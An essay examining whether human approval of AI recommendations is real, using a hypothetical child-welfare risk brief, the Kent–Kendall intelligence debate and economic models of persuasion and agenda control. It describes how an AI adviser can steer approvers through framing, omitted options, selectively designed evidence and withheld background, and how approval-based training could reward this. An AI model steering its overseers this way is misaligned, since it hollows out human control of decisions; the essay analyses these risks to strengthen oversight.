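# When the Adviser Controls the Framing: Is Human Authorization of AI Recommendations Real?

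## What it means for a human to authorize a recommendation

In many plans for keeping AI systems under human control, the AI system collects the information, works out the options and recommends one, and a person with the right to refuse approves the action before it goes ahead. Some companies already work this way. At One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications operator, an AI agent recommends how to manage the network's power use and people make the decision, according to MIT CISR, a research center on information systems. Lawmakers rely on this arrangement too. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. Far less work has gone into specifying what the human must do, and *Humanwashing* (2026) makes this complaint about human oversight, one of the AI industry's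 most popular assurances. Governments have long faced the same difficulty, because whoever prepares a decision can do much to determine its outcome.

### From question to signature

Suppose a county child protective services agency runs a hotline for reports that a child may be in danger. For each call, a screener either opens an investigation or closes the case. The agency has the staff to investigate about half the calls. Its director asks an AI system how to choose that half better, and gets back a six-page brief with a risk score for each type of call and three options. Under the first option, screeners go on as before. Under the second, the agency automatically closes the lowest-scoring fifth of calls and spends the time saved on the rest. Under the third, it investigates every call, which would take twice the staff. The system recommends the second option. The director reads the brief,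 asks about the cost, and signs.

The director is imaginary, but the technical core of her brief is real. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic to code a risk model of this kind using synthetic hotline records, and gave them similar tasks in healthcare and employment.

The adviser's influence begins with the choice of what to predict. The director wants to know which calls to investigate, but the system needs a definite outcome, so it picks one from the records and predicts whether someone will report the same child again within six months. Those records reflect the effects of earlier decisions. Suppose that for one type of call the chance of a new report is 50% if the agency closes the case and 10% if it investigates and helps the family. Screeners saw the danger and investigated 90% of these calls, so the recorded rate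 is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%. For another type of call the chance is 20% whatever the agency does. A model that learns from the records will rank the second type as riskier, although investigating prevents no new reports there and prevents four in every ten calls of the first type. The director needed the risk if the agency closes the case, but the model estimated the risk given how screeners handled such calls in the past.

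A known repair is to train the model only on cases that screeners closed. This works if the recorded facts capture whatever made screeners treat similar-looking calls differently, and if screeners closed at least some calls of every type. When the request gave no hint, none of the six models that Zhang and Coston tried first made the repair in the child-welfare task, and five newer models made it in 23% of their responses. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate was 99–100% across the whole study. For the newer models, a plain description of how screening affects outcomes was nearly always enough. The director would probably have received a sound model had she known what to ask, but nothing in the brief would have prompted her to ask it.

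The category "risk" in the brief means the chance of another phone call, so a malicious second report counts as a bad outcome and a child whose injuries nobody reports counts as a success. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes the general pattern in which need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score, and people then encounter the decision in those terms. Zhang and Coston cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

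The system draws its evidence from the hotline database because that data is in tidy columns. It leaves out screeners' notes and the families' own accounts, which are harder to process, and the director has no list of what is missing.

The wording of a caveat matters more than it seems to. In 57% of their child-welfare responses without a hint (86 of 150), the newer models acknowledged in the accompanying text that screening decisions affect outcomes, but their code failed to deal with it. Some responses described their predictions as risk under historical screening practices. That phrase would be accurate and even candid on page five of a brief, but readers would learn almost nothing from it unless they already knew that predicting risk this way can reverse the ranking.

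The third option is unaffordable and makes the second look moderate. The options leave out a fourth, in which a high score can add a call to the investigation list but a low score can never remove one. This framing may have largely settled the director's decision before the director reaches the recommendation.

### The terms, and a test

The AI system in this story is the *adviser*, the person, office or system that prepares the information, options or recommendation. The director is the *decider*, who has the right to approve, reject or change what the adviser proposes. Her signature is an *authorization*, the approval required before the action may go ahead. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) similarly defines authority as permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision. Authority usually includes more than the power to approve or reject.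 In the air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a controller can accept the AI recommendation, override it, modify it, check it with someone else, switch off some of the AI functions or escalate.

*Framing* is the choice of question, categories, evidence, wording and options presented to the decider. A *lean* is the adviser's preference for one defensible option over another, whether or not the adviser states it. For example, reasonable people differ on how many investigations of innocent families are justified to find one child in danger, and an adviser who prefers one answer has a lean, which may be honest. A lean is different from an error, such as predicting the wrong quantity. A *ratification* is an approval that adds none of the decider's own judgment to what the adviser had already settled.

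Whether a person has authorized a recommendation or only ratified it depends on what they would have done in slightly different circumstances. Their approval is real to the degree that their choice would change if the merits of the case or their own aims changed, but not if the adviser merely favored a different option.

Both halves are necessary. If a director signs everything an excellent adviser sends her, her choices follow the merits closely because the recommendations do. But she would also have signed if the adviser had leaned the other way on a close call, so her approval adds nothing. If she decided by tossing a coin, the adviser's lean wouldn't affect her decision, but neither would the facts. The director with the six-page brief does badly on both counts. If the agency's services had been twice as effective, the scores for the families they help would have looked even safer, and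 she would have signed the same page. If the system had leaned toward leaving calls to screeners, it could have written an equally reasonable brief for that, and she would probably have signed it.

The word "only" mostly answers the objection that an experienced adviser's preference is itself evidence, which a sensible decider should weigh. If the adviser prefers an option because of something in the file, a different preference would mean a different file, so the merits would have changed too. That leaves the preference the adviser would have had whatever the file contained.

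The test's reference to the decider's aims is harder to defend. Ji argues that AI systems increasingly enter decisions while people are still working out what they want, and that people with many options can still appear to have a meaningful choice. A decider could then faithfully follow aims that the adviser had shaped. I do not think the test can fully resolve this problem. It is safest when the aims were recorded before the brief arrived, for example in a statute or a written list of priorities.

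Nobody can rerun a single decision with a different adviser, so there the test is only a thought experiment. Over many decisions, someone can deliberately vary which way the adviser leans. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), where a coin flip set an AI agent's lean and professional analysts went along with it 86% of the time. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) applies a related idea to the stated reasons for a decision, which should hold up when someone changes the case slightly. If they don't, the choice may have had other causes.

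A right of veto alone does not meet the test. The director can refuse the second option, but that leaves her with current practice or a plan she cannot pay for. Refusing will not get her the fourth option, because she has never heard of it. She also needs a reason to refuse, and the best one is in the code. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the general problem as a paradox in which a human who decides after seeing the AI output keeps the final say but may become worse at using it, because she now has to tell good advice from bad. Scholars of organizations distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. Zheng and colleagues regard an approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. Counting vetoes would not show whether a director has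 real authority either, because one who rejected every fifth brief at random would look independent without having any useful influence.

Agreeing with the adviser doesn't fail the test either. A careful decider will agree with good advice most of the time, and the test is whether she would have rejected a bad brief. Disagreeing can also be a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* reports that people who disagree with correct AI advice do not adopt it often enough. A director who signs 98 of 100 briefs may be judging them closely or not at all, and we can't tell which from that number alone.

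### The precedent in intelligence

Governments have long divided labor this way in their intelligence services, and the US system took roughly its present form in the late 1940s. Collectors recruit sources with access to foreign governments, photograph missile sites from satellites and intercept communications. Analysts piece this material together and write down what it probably means. Policy officials and military commanders read the result and decide what to do. On large, uncertain questions, analysts produce an *estimate*, a formal judgment about something nobody can yet know. The best-known kind is the US National Intelligence Estimate. *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's own journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes this arrangement as a delegation in which deciders hand over their senses and their sense-making.

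That is close to the director's position. The official cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, the director cannot retrain the risk model, and both depend on an adviser who knows more than they do and may have a view. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst entertained and the source biases she weighed are not passed on with the finished document. Intelligence services have had decades of failures, inquiries and attempted remedies on this point, which is more than the field of AI oversight has.

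The parallel is imperfect because intelligence analysts traditionally don't recommend policy, whereas an AI system can gather and judge the evidence, draft the options and recommend one in a single pass. The services themselves are moving in that direction. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time instead of in the traditional sequence.

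AI advisers also work at far greater volume. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a practitioner's essay, describes a reviewer looking at her fortieth AI proposal of the day at 4:30 p.m. If she started at 8:30 a.m. and did nothing else, she has had an average of twelve minutes for each. The essay cites a survey of 400 IT decision-makers in which only 5% reported letting AI run processes fully or partly on its own, so people like her presumably review a great deal of AI work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that such approval degrades into rubber-stamping as the flow increases, so the same reviewer might pass the test on the first proposal of the day but fail it on the fortieth. It also warns that when an agent acts over a long task, human approval of every action is impossible by construction.

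One model may advise many deciders at once. If fifty counties each relied on their own analyst, and the analysts' leans were unrelated, those leans would largely cancel out, and the average would typically deviate by about a seventh as much as a single analyst. If all fifty consult the same model, the average keeps the model's full lean. A director who phones her neighbors to check the recommendation will hear that they reached the same conclusion, and will reasonably but wrongly take this as confirmation. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that the researchers behind the coin-flip trial warned of such a false consensus and said it could weaken the independence of safety reviews of AI itself. A state auditor who used the same model to help examine the fifty decisions would probably find them sound.

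## How close an adviser should be to the decider: the Kent–Kendall dispute

A director who relies on an adviser must decide how much the adviser should know about what she wants. An adviser who knows her aims can look for the options she would care about, but can also learn which answers please her. In 1949 Sherman Kent and Willmoore Kendall, Yale professors who had worked for the wartime government, disagreed about this choice in US intelligence. Kent, a historian, wanted to keep analysts in their own organization, apart from the officials who used their work. Kendall, a political philosopher, thought that such analysts would miss the most important part of the job. Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, quotes both men at length and follows their influence through four decades at the CIA, where Davis had served under Kent. He doubts that the two men ever really debated. Kent apparently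 never answered Kendall's review in print, though he kept a torn-out copy on which he mocked Kendall's claim to experience as an intelligence "official."

### Kent's compromise

During the Second World War, Kent worked in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner. In 1942 his team wrote studies of North African ports and railways for the coming Allied invasion. According to *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002), the military customers could hardly believe so much useful information existed. After the war the State Department took over the branch and put its analysts under the heads of the department's regional policy bureaus. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, published in 1949.

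In that book, intelligence is a service to the officials who set the objectives, draft the plans and carry them out. Analysts keep these officials well informed and point to the "stubborn fact" they may be neglecting. Analysts also "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice," but only when officials ask.

Kent worried that analysts would skew their work toward what the boss hoped or feared, even if no president demanded false conclusions. By "policy" he also meant the "slant" or "line" that any office develops about its own work. If analysts worked directly for policy officials, he expected the officials to use them as extra operating staff, waste their time on trivial questions and let research standards slip. He thought good administration could fix these problems, at least in part, but he saw no solution to the skewing. He argued that analysts on hard questions had enough trouble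 avoiding unsound judgments without also wondering which conclusion the boss wanted.

The difference probably lies in what a manager can observe. A manager can see that an analyst spent the week drafting cables, but can't tell a slanted estimate of 60% from an honest one on an uncertain question, and the analyst herself may not know which she has written. A rule against slanting would be hard to enforce, so Kent wanted the analyst not to report to the policy boss at all.

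Even so, Kent judged that too much distance was the greater danger. He called analysis that officials ignore "useless," and thought analysts could not be useful without knowing what officials were trying to do. He did not expect officials to seek analysts out, because officials doubted both the quality of the work and the analysts' willingness to answer for it. Kent joked that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer must have been high on the list of survivors at Balaclava. He thought the two sides could rely less on good relations when the issue was more important.

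These two judgments seem to conflict, but they are compatible if, of the two dangers, only distance can be remedied. People can reduce distance by meeting, talking and asking for guidance, although Kent warned that the effect fades when the effort stops. He had no such remedy for slant. His compromise was to keep the organizations separate and to try "every known device" to make each side familiar with the other.

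### Kendall's reply

Kendall's review, "The Function of Intelligence," appeared in *World Politics* in July 1949. He agreed with Kent that analysts needed guidance and weren't getting it on the great decisions of foreign policy, but he thought Kent was far too calm about this. His main objection was to how analysts saw their own work. He wrote that since Pearl Harbor they had had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction" and treated the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine," so that their job was to tell planners what was on it. Kendall wanted them to help leaders change what happened.

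Kendall illustrated the difference between absolute and contingent predictions with General Charles de Gaulle, France's wartime leader, who was then out of office. An absolute prediction would be that de Gaulle will come to power six months from today. A contingent prediction would list the factors that will determine whether and when he comes to power, and describe how outsiders could influence them.

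Kendall gave no numbers, but invented ones make the contrast clearer. Suppose the governing coalition in Paris has a 50% chance of collapsing within six months. De Gaulle has a 55% chance of taking power in that time if it collapses and a 5% chance if it survives, so his overall chance is 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 5%, or 30%. If American loans would cut the risk of collapse to 20% and change nothing else, his chance with the loans would be 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5%, or 15%. An analyst working in the absolute style reports only the 30%, while one working in the contingent style also reports that the loans would lower it to 15%.

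The 30% figure rests on the unstated assumption that Washington will do nothing new. The child-welfare risk model had the same fault, since it was built on the assumption that screeners would act as they had in the past. Kendall blamed analysts' habit of making this assumption on the rule that kept intelligence out of domestic affairs. He said that research had to stop at "the 3-mile limit," the edge of US waters, even when a line of inquiry crossed it, and that reports never considered any American policy except the one in force. He may have overstated the rule. *THE CONTENT OF INTELLIGENCE*, a declassified CIA text whose chapter heading is "Intelligence Is Knowledge," excludes all knowledge of the domestic scene but describes that knowledge as the kind that underlies police work. Kendall was still right about the rule's effect if analysts read the exclusion broadly.

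Kendall also thought Kent had picked the wrong reader. Kent's analysts would serve the government's policy planners. Kendall thought their most crucial task was to reach the "politically responsible laymen," the elected leaders who answer for the results, and to supply the knowledge that determines the "pictures" of the world in their heads. He took that phrase from the journalist Walter Lippmann. To do this well, analysts would need training in social theory, time to think, and a good filing system.

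This is a strong argument, because leaders act on some picture of the situation whether or not analysts supply it. If analysts hold back, the leader will get that picture from an ambassador, a newspaper or the last war, and will be no freer. A leader who knows which factors she can change is also better able to pursue aims the analyst dislikes. But whoever supplies the picture has great power over a leader who has no other picture to compare it with, and Kendall offers no check on that power in the passages Davis quotes. Some contemporaries, probably including Kent, called Kendall's mixing of the two roles irresponsible.

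### Omission and selection

Both advisers in the French example frame the decision. The detached one does so by reporting only the 30% and leaving out the loans. Kent would have let him study the loans on request, but an official who has read only "30%" has little reason to ask. She may also put the report aside, because it gives her nothing to do.

The engaged adviser frames the decision by choosing which options to analyze, and here she has picked the loans. Suppose Washington could also open friendly talks with de Gaulle, so that his return would do the United States little harm. An analyst who fears de Gaulle may never think of this, and officials will then argue about the size of the loan instead of whether to keep him out at all. Officials can also influence the adviser. If the official she sees every day has spent a month campaigning for the loans, she may find herself estimating that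 they would cut the chance of his return to 10%.

Kent's ban on indicating a choice would help less here than it seems to, because a page that shows 15% beside 30% can steer the decider almost as much as a recommendation would, even though it contains none.

A decider may never learn or use what a detached adviser knows, so the main danger is that an approval will not reflect the merits of the case. The main danger with an engaged adviser is that the approval will reflect the adviser's own leanings. Davis addresses the same problem from the analyst's side in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003), rejecting both objectivity without impact and impact without objectivity.

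### Forty years of practice

Kent returned to government in 1950 and from 1952 to 1967 ran the Office of National Estimates, the CIA unit that produced the government's formal estimates. Davis says Kent's compromise worked fairly well in the 1950s. President Eisenhower held planned meetings of the National Security Council, and the briefing books regularly included estimates or took account of them. For part of the decade, the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, who had been law students together, shared a drive to work. Kennedy governed less formally, and the CIA moved out to Virginia. Ray Cline, who ran CIA analysis in the 1960s, compared Eisenhower's policymaking to football, with a play for the analysts in every huddle, and Kennedy's to basketball, with everyone in constant motion. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had little regard for the CIA's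 analysts.

In 1949 Kent wrote that intelligence must know "the doer's mind," but he later favored more distance from policymakers. In his memoirs he seemed proud of never having bothered to learn where key officials stood on the subject of an estimate. He warned a colleague that analysts who went downtown to policymakers' offices would begin to serve power rather than truth. He also thought that analysts who put influence ahead of being right and being believed could become one more unwanted voice in the policy argument.

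After he retired, Kent became less sure that one distance could suit every task. Davis, in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, reconstructs his view from handwritten lecture notes, most of them from 1971 to 1973. Kent thought that analysts and officials worked too far apart on warnings. In his view, a warning was complete only when the official had heard it, believed it and acted on it. But analysts dread missing something, so they tend to warn too often. Officials know this and also know that even a minor crisis in a small country can put perhaps a hundred officers to work on plans, so they discount what they hear. To persuade them, an analyst would have to push his conclusions beyond his evidence. Kent wrote that analysts seldom did so, because "It ain't honest." Still, distance can distort analysis too, because an adviser who isn't believed has a reason to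 exaggerate.

Kent thought that analysts and officials were too close when it came to judging what an adversary intended. When an estimate with odds of three to one is published, everyone knows it has one chance in four of being wrong. Over the following months, readers come to treat it as a definite yes, and the analysts find it hard to reopen. Kent thought this was worst with what he called a "Siamese twin", an estimate whose conclusion officials had already reached themselves.

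Kent's best example was Cuba. In September 1962 his office judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles there, largely because doing so would break with Soviet practice. After the missiles were discovered, Kent asked four senior American diplomats, all leading experts on the Soviet Union, what they had thought at the time, and all four said they had believed the estimate. The one doubter had been the CIA's director, John McCone, who had an intuition but no argument that could have persuaded the others.

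In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, Brown (2020) blames the same error on distance. Brown, a former intelligence officer, argues that Kent's analysts were too far from policymaking to know how the United States had provoked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, by placing missiles in Turkey. But the four diplomats were among the president's advisers and presumably knew about Turkey, and they still believed the estimate. Kent is the source for their answers, and his office had made the mistake. If he reported them fairly, though, his analysts might well have reached the same conclusion even with better access to policy and more facts. Kent's office was formally separate from the officials but shared their assumptions, so its agreement made them more confident without giving them much more evidence.

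Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, pushed hardest for closeness. He had served on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s and thought the agency's analysts understood how every government worked except the American one. He wanted every assessment to explain what its main judgments meant for US policy, and preferably to identify a threat or an opportunity for the officials who would read it. He wrote that analysts had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers" to be relevant and timely. Davis, who taught a course for experienced analysts in those years, heard his students cite Kent to resist Gates's demands. Analysts nevertheless began writing many more memoranda at officials' request and giving more briefings, and new centers for counterterrorism and counternarcotics put them beside collectors and operations officers. Kent had worried that closeness would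 bias analysis, and at Gates's 1991 confirmation hearings to head the CIA, former colleagues accused him of slanting it.

It is hard to say which arrangement worked better. Davis wrote that determining what had worked and why would take a whole book, and his own comparison of decades cannot separate the effects of doctrine from those of presidents, personalities and the distance to Virginia. The comparison also mostly records whether officials used the analysis, not whether it was right. One of the misjudgments in Kent's notes, the failure to foresee close Soviet ties with Egypt in 1955, dates from the decade when relations were at their best. A senior official praised the support he got from CIA analysts in 1989–90, after Gates's changes, but added that he had worked hard at the relationship. Years later the office that oversees US intelligence chose to leave small specialist units close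 to the customers they served because it expected to lose too much insight and trust by moving them. That was also a judgment, and nobody had measured whether officials with close advisers made better decisions, or how far those decisions followed the advisers' leanings.

The wartime studies of North Africa suggest that how close an adviser should be to the decider depends on the question. Kent's team worked to military deadlines on what its customers needed, and the studies were a great success. But the team was describing ports and railways, and an officer planning a landing wants to know the true depth of the harbor. Closeness is riskier when the question is uncertain and the official has already committed himself to an answer.

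### Attempts to have both

Davis concluded that the two doctrines were compatible. Analysts already spent a year or two on loan to policy offices, doing those offices' normal work, and he asked why they could not also do so for a week or a day, provided nobody presented that work as an intelligence assessment. In 2003 Davis went further and defended "action analysis," in which the analyst identifies plausible initiatives and weighs their costs and benefits, and the official chooses and bears the responsibility. He also held that officials may substitute their own question for the one analysts preferred to answer.

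He had a good reason for giving officials that power. Davis explains that when analysts call something unlikely, they usually mean the odds are about three to one against it, and they are ready to move on. An official with an agenda may think a one-in-four chance is well worth pursuing. The two can agree on the odds and still disagree about whether the possibility belongs in the briefing, because that depends on what each stands to gain or lose. An analyst who drops it for being unlikely has therefore made a small policy choice, probably without noticing.

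Action analysis does less to limit the adviser's control over the list of options. The AI system in the hotline example would have met Davis's standard just by leaving out its recommendation. The director would still never have heard of the fourth option, because the adviser decides which initiatives are plausible enough to mention.

Later critics wanted to involve the official before that list exists. Moore (2011), in *Sensemaking*, proposed that intelligence professionals work with deciders to explain data that are "sparse, noisy, and uncertain." *Review of Sensemaking* (2022) observes that this blurs the sharp distinction Americans draw between intelligence and policy. Brown welcomes this because he thinks the distinction makes intelligence easy to dismiss. He cites a contemporary of Kent's who noted in 1962 that officials made most policy decisions without intelligence. He adds that officials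 who do use it often pick out whatever supports a decision they have already made. Involving analysts from the start might therefore reduce politicization, the bending of analysis to suit a policy.

Joint work can strengthen authorization, because a decider who helped choose the question and the categories has put some of her own judgment into the result before she signs it. But she and her adviser may then share every assumption, as the analysts and the diplomats did over Cuba. Brown answers that doctors and lawyers work closely with their clients and still tell them what they don't want to hear. That is true, but much of their independence comes from outside the relationship, since a patient, for example, cannot revoke a doctor's license. Kent wanted a separate organization to protect advisers' independence in the same way.

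### Delegating the analysis to AI

Martin describes intelligence as a delegation of the decider's senses and sense-making, and the two carry different risks. An official who delegates her senses depends on someone else's satellite photographs, which another analyst can re-examine. When she delegates her sense-making, she also gives up much of the framing. Martin's essay, subtitled *Intelligence Delegation for Intelligence Analysis*, extends the idea to AI. The analyst to whom the official delegates may now delegate to a model. The analyst then becomes a decider too, approving a draft she did not reason out herself, and the official relies on an approval that may have been only a ratification.

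Kent wrote in 1965 that "the thoughtful man" could never be replaced as the supreme intelligence device. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026) reported that the CIA had used AI to write an intelligence report with no human involvement. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years.

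Some current writing takes Gates's side. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* describes policymaking as changing minute by minute and asks how to make AI the default starting point of intelligence work. *Emergent Intelligence* is closer to Kendall's view, since its combined teams of people and AI would also try to shape an adversary's behavior. In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) makes essentially Kent's objection, that this risks blurring analysis with advocacy for a policy or an operation. One system could end up both supplying the plan and assessing whether it had worked.

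AI also changes the balance of dangers that Kent described. He feared distance more than closeness, partly because officials did not trust analysts enough to use their work. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and analysts may give them too much weight. If people trust the adviser too easily, this reason for moving closer is much weaker. Kent's other reason still holds, because an AI system has to know what the decider is trying to achieve.

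Analysis can now become slanted without pressure from a boss. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that these pressures are structural and rarely show up as immediate errors, which would make them about as hard to manage as the slant that worried Kent. Kent's remedy was that someone other than the policy official should employ the analyst. The nearest equivalent for an AI adviser would be for someone other than the decider's office to choose the model and write its standing instructions, while the decider still supplied the aims.

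The Cipher Brief has also published a proposal that deals with omission more directly. Analysts have always had to compress their work into a short document, but AI tools could record each step and give the official a searchable log of the analysis instead of a finished summary. An official reading about France could then look up the possibilities that the analyst had considered and dropped. Searching the log would take time, and Kent described officials as people whose circuits were already overloaded. The log would also not include the idea of talking to de Gaulle if neither the analyst nor the model had thought of it.

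## How an approver can keep the veto and lose the decision

An overloaded official can sign most of what reaches her desk and still keep all her formal power. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have modeled her position mathematically. In four well-known models, the decider reasons correctly, understands what the adviser wants and has the final say, but still loses much of her control over the outcome. The cause of the loss is different in each model.

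### A decider with too little time

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a boss and a subordinate who choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates them. Each either learns everything about the projects or learns nothing. A boss who knows the facts picks her own favorite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his favorite. She approves it because it is usually acceptable to her and at least one of the other projects would be a disaster, but she can't tell which. If neither knows anything, they do nothing.

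Suppose the decider has a 10% chance of learning the facts and the adviser independently has a 90% chance. She makes her own choice in 10% of cases. In another 81% (0.9 × 0.9), only the adviser knows the facts, and his proposal goes through. In the remaining 9%, neither does, and nothing happens. The decider has formal authority over every case, but the adviser has real authority in 81% of them.

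The cost to her depends on how often the two want the same thing. Suppose the adviser's favorite is also hers 80% of the time and is worth nothing to her otherwise. Then about 16 of the 81 approvals are for projects she would have replaced if she had known the facts. She could catch more of them by working harder, but that may not pay. Write B for the value of her favorite project, α for the share of that value she can expect from the adviser's favorite (0.8 here), and g(E) for the cost of her own effort. Her expected payoff is

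EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term covers the cases where she learns the facts, and the second covers those she leaves to the adviser. When she learns the facts of one more case, she gains B but gives up the eαB she could have expected from the adviser. She should therefore work harder only until the cost of a little more effort equals the net gain, or (1 − αe)B = g′(E). If B is 100, the net gain is 28, compared with 100 if the adviser knew nothing.

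Suppose her effort costs 140E². Her best choice is then E = 0.1, which gives her a payoff of 73.4. If she raised E to 0.5, she would correct many more of the adviser's proposals, but the effort would cost 35 and leave her with 51. So a busy decider can be right to stay ignorant, and she has more reason to stay ignorant when her adviser is better.

A heavier workload makes this worse. If she oversees ten such advisers and the burden depends on her total effort, she does best to put in only enough effort for a 1% chance of learning the facts of any one case. A reviewer facing her fortieth AI proposal of the day is in roughly this position. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that when delay is harmful enough and the adviser's aims are close enough to hers, she does best to approve without looking at all.

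They also see a benefit in her neglect. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a boss who interferes less gets more initiative. They conclude that a firm does best when its bosses have somewhat too much to do, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable. This benefit probably matters less with an AI adviser, while the director still loses control. How thoroughly an AI system analyzes a case depends on its training and on how much computing someone pays for, and there is no obvious reason for it to do less because the director might say no.

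The adviser may also prefer to keep her ignorant. Suppose he could give her background that would make the projects easier for her to investigate. If she learns the facts, he gets his favorite only when the two agree, which is 80% of the time, compared with 90% if she doesn't, because he then gets it whenever he knows the facts himself. He therefore gains by withholding the background, and would share it only if the two were more likely to agree than he was to learn the facts. The better informed he is, the harder that condition is to meet. *Advice and Competence* (2025) also describes tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect from him.

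The approver's veto can still protect her from the worst outcome, though it doesn't get her the best one. If the adviser might propose a project that would do her real harm, she can refuse to sign until he proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Aghion and Tirole point out that this requires evidence she can verify.

### An honest investigation with a planned result

An approver with plenty of time can still lose control of the decision if someone else chooses what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a judge and a prosecutor. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full result. He wants a conviction in every case. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely.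 Before any investigation, both think guilt is 30% likely.

Suppose 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does better with a test that incriminates all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones, which makes 30 guilty and 30 innocent. Each of these 60 is exactly 50% likely to be guilty given the result, so the judge convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

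The prosecutor cannot get more than 60%, because honest evidence cannot change what the judge believes on average. If a share q of the results raise her belief to 50% and the rest lower it to zero, the average must still be the 30% she started with:

q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0.3, so q = 0.6.

If the prosecutor made the test incriminate more innocent people, an incriminating result would leave the judge less than 50% sure of guilt, and she would acquit. In general, the highest conviction rate he can achieve is her initial probability of guilt divided by the probability she requires to convict.

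The judge knows all of this, including why the prosecutor chose the test, but she can't do better by ignoring the result. She would be right about 70 defendants if she acquitted everyone, and she is also right about 70 if she follows the test (40 innocent and 30 guilty). The investigation therefore doesn't make her right more often, although it is accurate as far as it goes and nobody has lied. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the adviser loses nothing by reducing his evidence to a recommendation that the decider always follows. A rational decider can therefore agree every time with an adviser who wants something quite different.

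An AI system that picks the outcome to predict, the data and the statistical test has much the same power as the prosecutor. In the hotline example, predicting another report within six months was a choice about what to investigate. The system would not have to plan any of this. If its developers trained it on whether people approved its recommendations, the training could favor the kinds of analysis that win approval.

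The arithmetic suggests two defenses. One is a stricter standard of proof, fixed in advance. If a rule allowed the judge to convict only when the probability of guilt was at least 90%, the prosecutor's best conviction rate would fall to 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 33%. Of the 100 defendants, she would wrongly convict about three and judge the other 97 correctly. The rule has to be binding because she would otherwise be tempted to convict at 60%.

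The other defense is to avoid all-or-nothing choices. The prosecutor gains only because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction when the likelihood of guilt reaches 50%. If she could set a penalty in proportion to that likelihood, the average penalty would be 30% of the maximum under any honest investigation. An approve-or-reject button creates the same kind of jump. If a director could instead expand a program gradually as the evidence improved, her adviser would have less to gain.

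Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, find a similar averaging effect when an AI system hides its reasons. When a doctor disagrees with an AI system about a scan, she may have overlooked something, or the two may have weighed the same evidence differently. She yields more readily in the first case. Suppose she would think disease 80% likely if she learned that she had missed a spot, and 40% likely if she learned that they only weighed the evidence differently. If she knew the reason, she would accept the system's recommendation only when she had missed a spot. But if the system gives only its conclusion and she thinks the two explanations equally likely, she will put the chance of disease at 60% and accept the recommendation in both cases.

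In this model, hiding the AI system's reasons can improve decisions. The system is unbiased and gives its best guess, while some doctors reject good advice to look skilled. Not knowing the reasons can also lead a doctor to order another test. With a biased adviser, however, the same averaging would make its weak arguments more credible because its others are strong.

### One offer and a poor fallback

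Suppose now that the director of the child-welfare agency knows every relevant fact. She has 20 investigators and wants 50. Her adviser wants as many as possible and makes a single offer. If she refuses it, she keeps the 20. If she dislikes having 30 too many as much as having 30 too few, she will accept any offer up to 80, so the adviser offers 80.

A decider with ideal m and fallback q accepts an offer x when |x − m| ≤ |q − m|. With an ideal of 50 and a fallback of 20, the highest offer she will accept is 2m − q = 80. The adviser could get 100 if her fallback were 0 but only 60 if it were 40, and he could not move her from her ideal if it were 50.

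Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed this model for local referendums in which a body such as a school board proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. They assumed only that each voter had an ideal level of spending and liked a budget less the further it moved from that level in either direction, without requiring the symmetric losses that produce the 80. The proposer could get more as the fallback got worse.

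The director is no better off with 80 investigators than she was with 20, so the adviser gets all the benefit of the change. Her veto keeps the number between 20 and 80, but the adviser's preference determines where in that range it falls. An adviser who shared her aims would have proposed 50, and one who wanted as few investigators as possible would have proposed no change.

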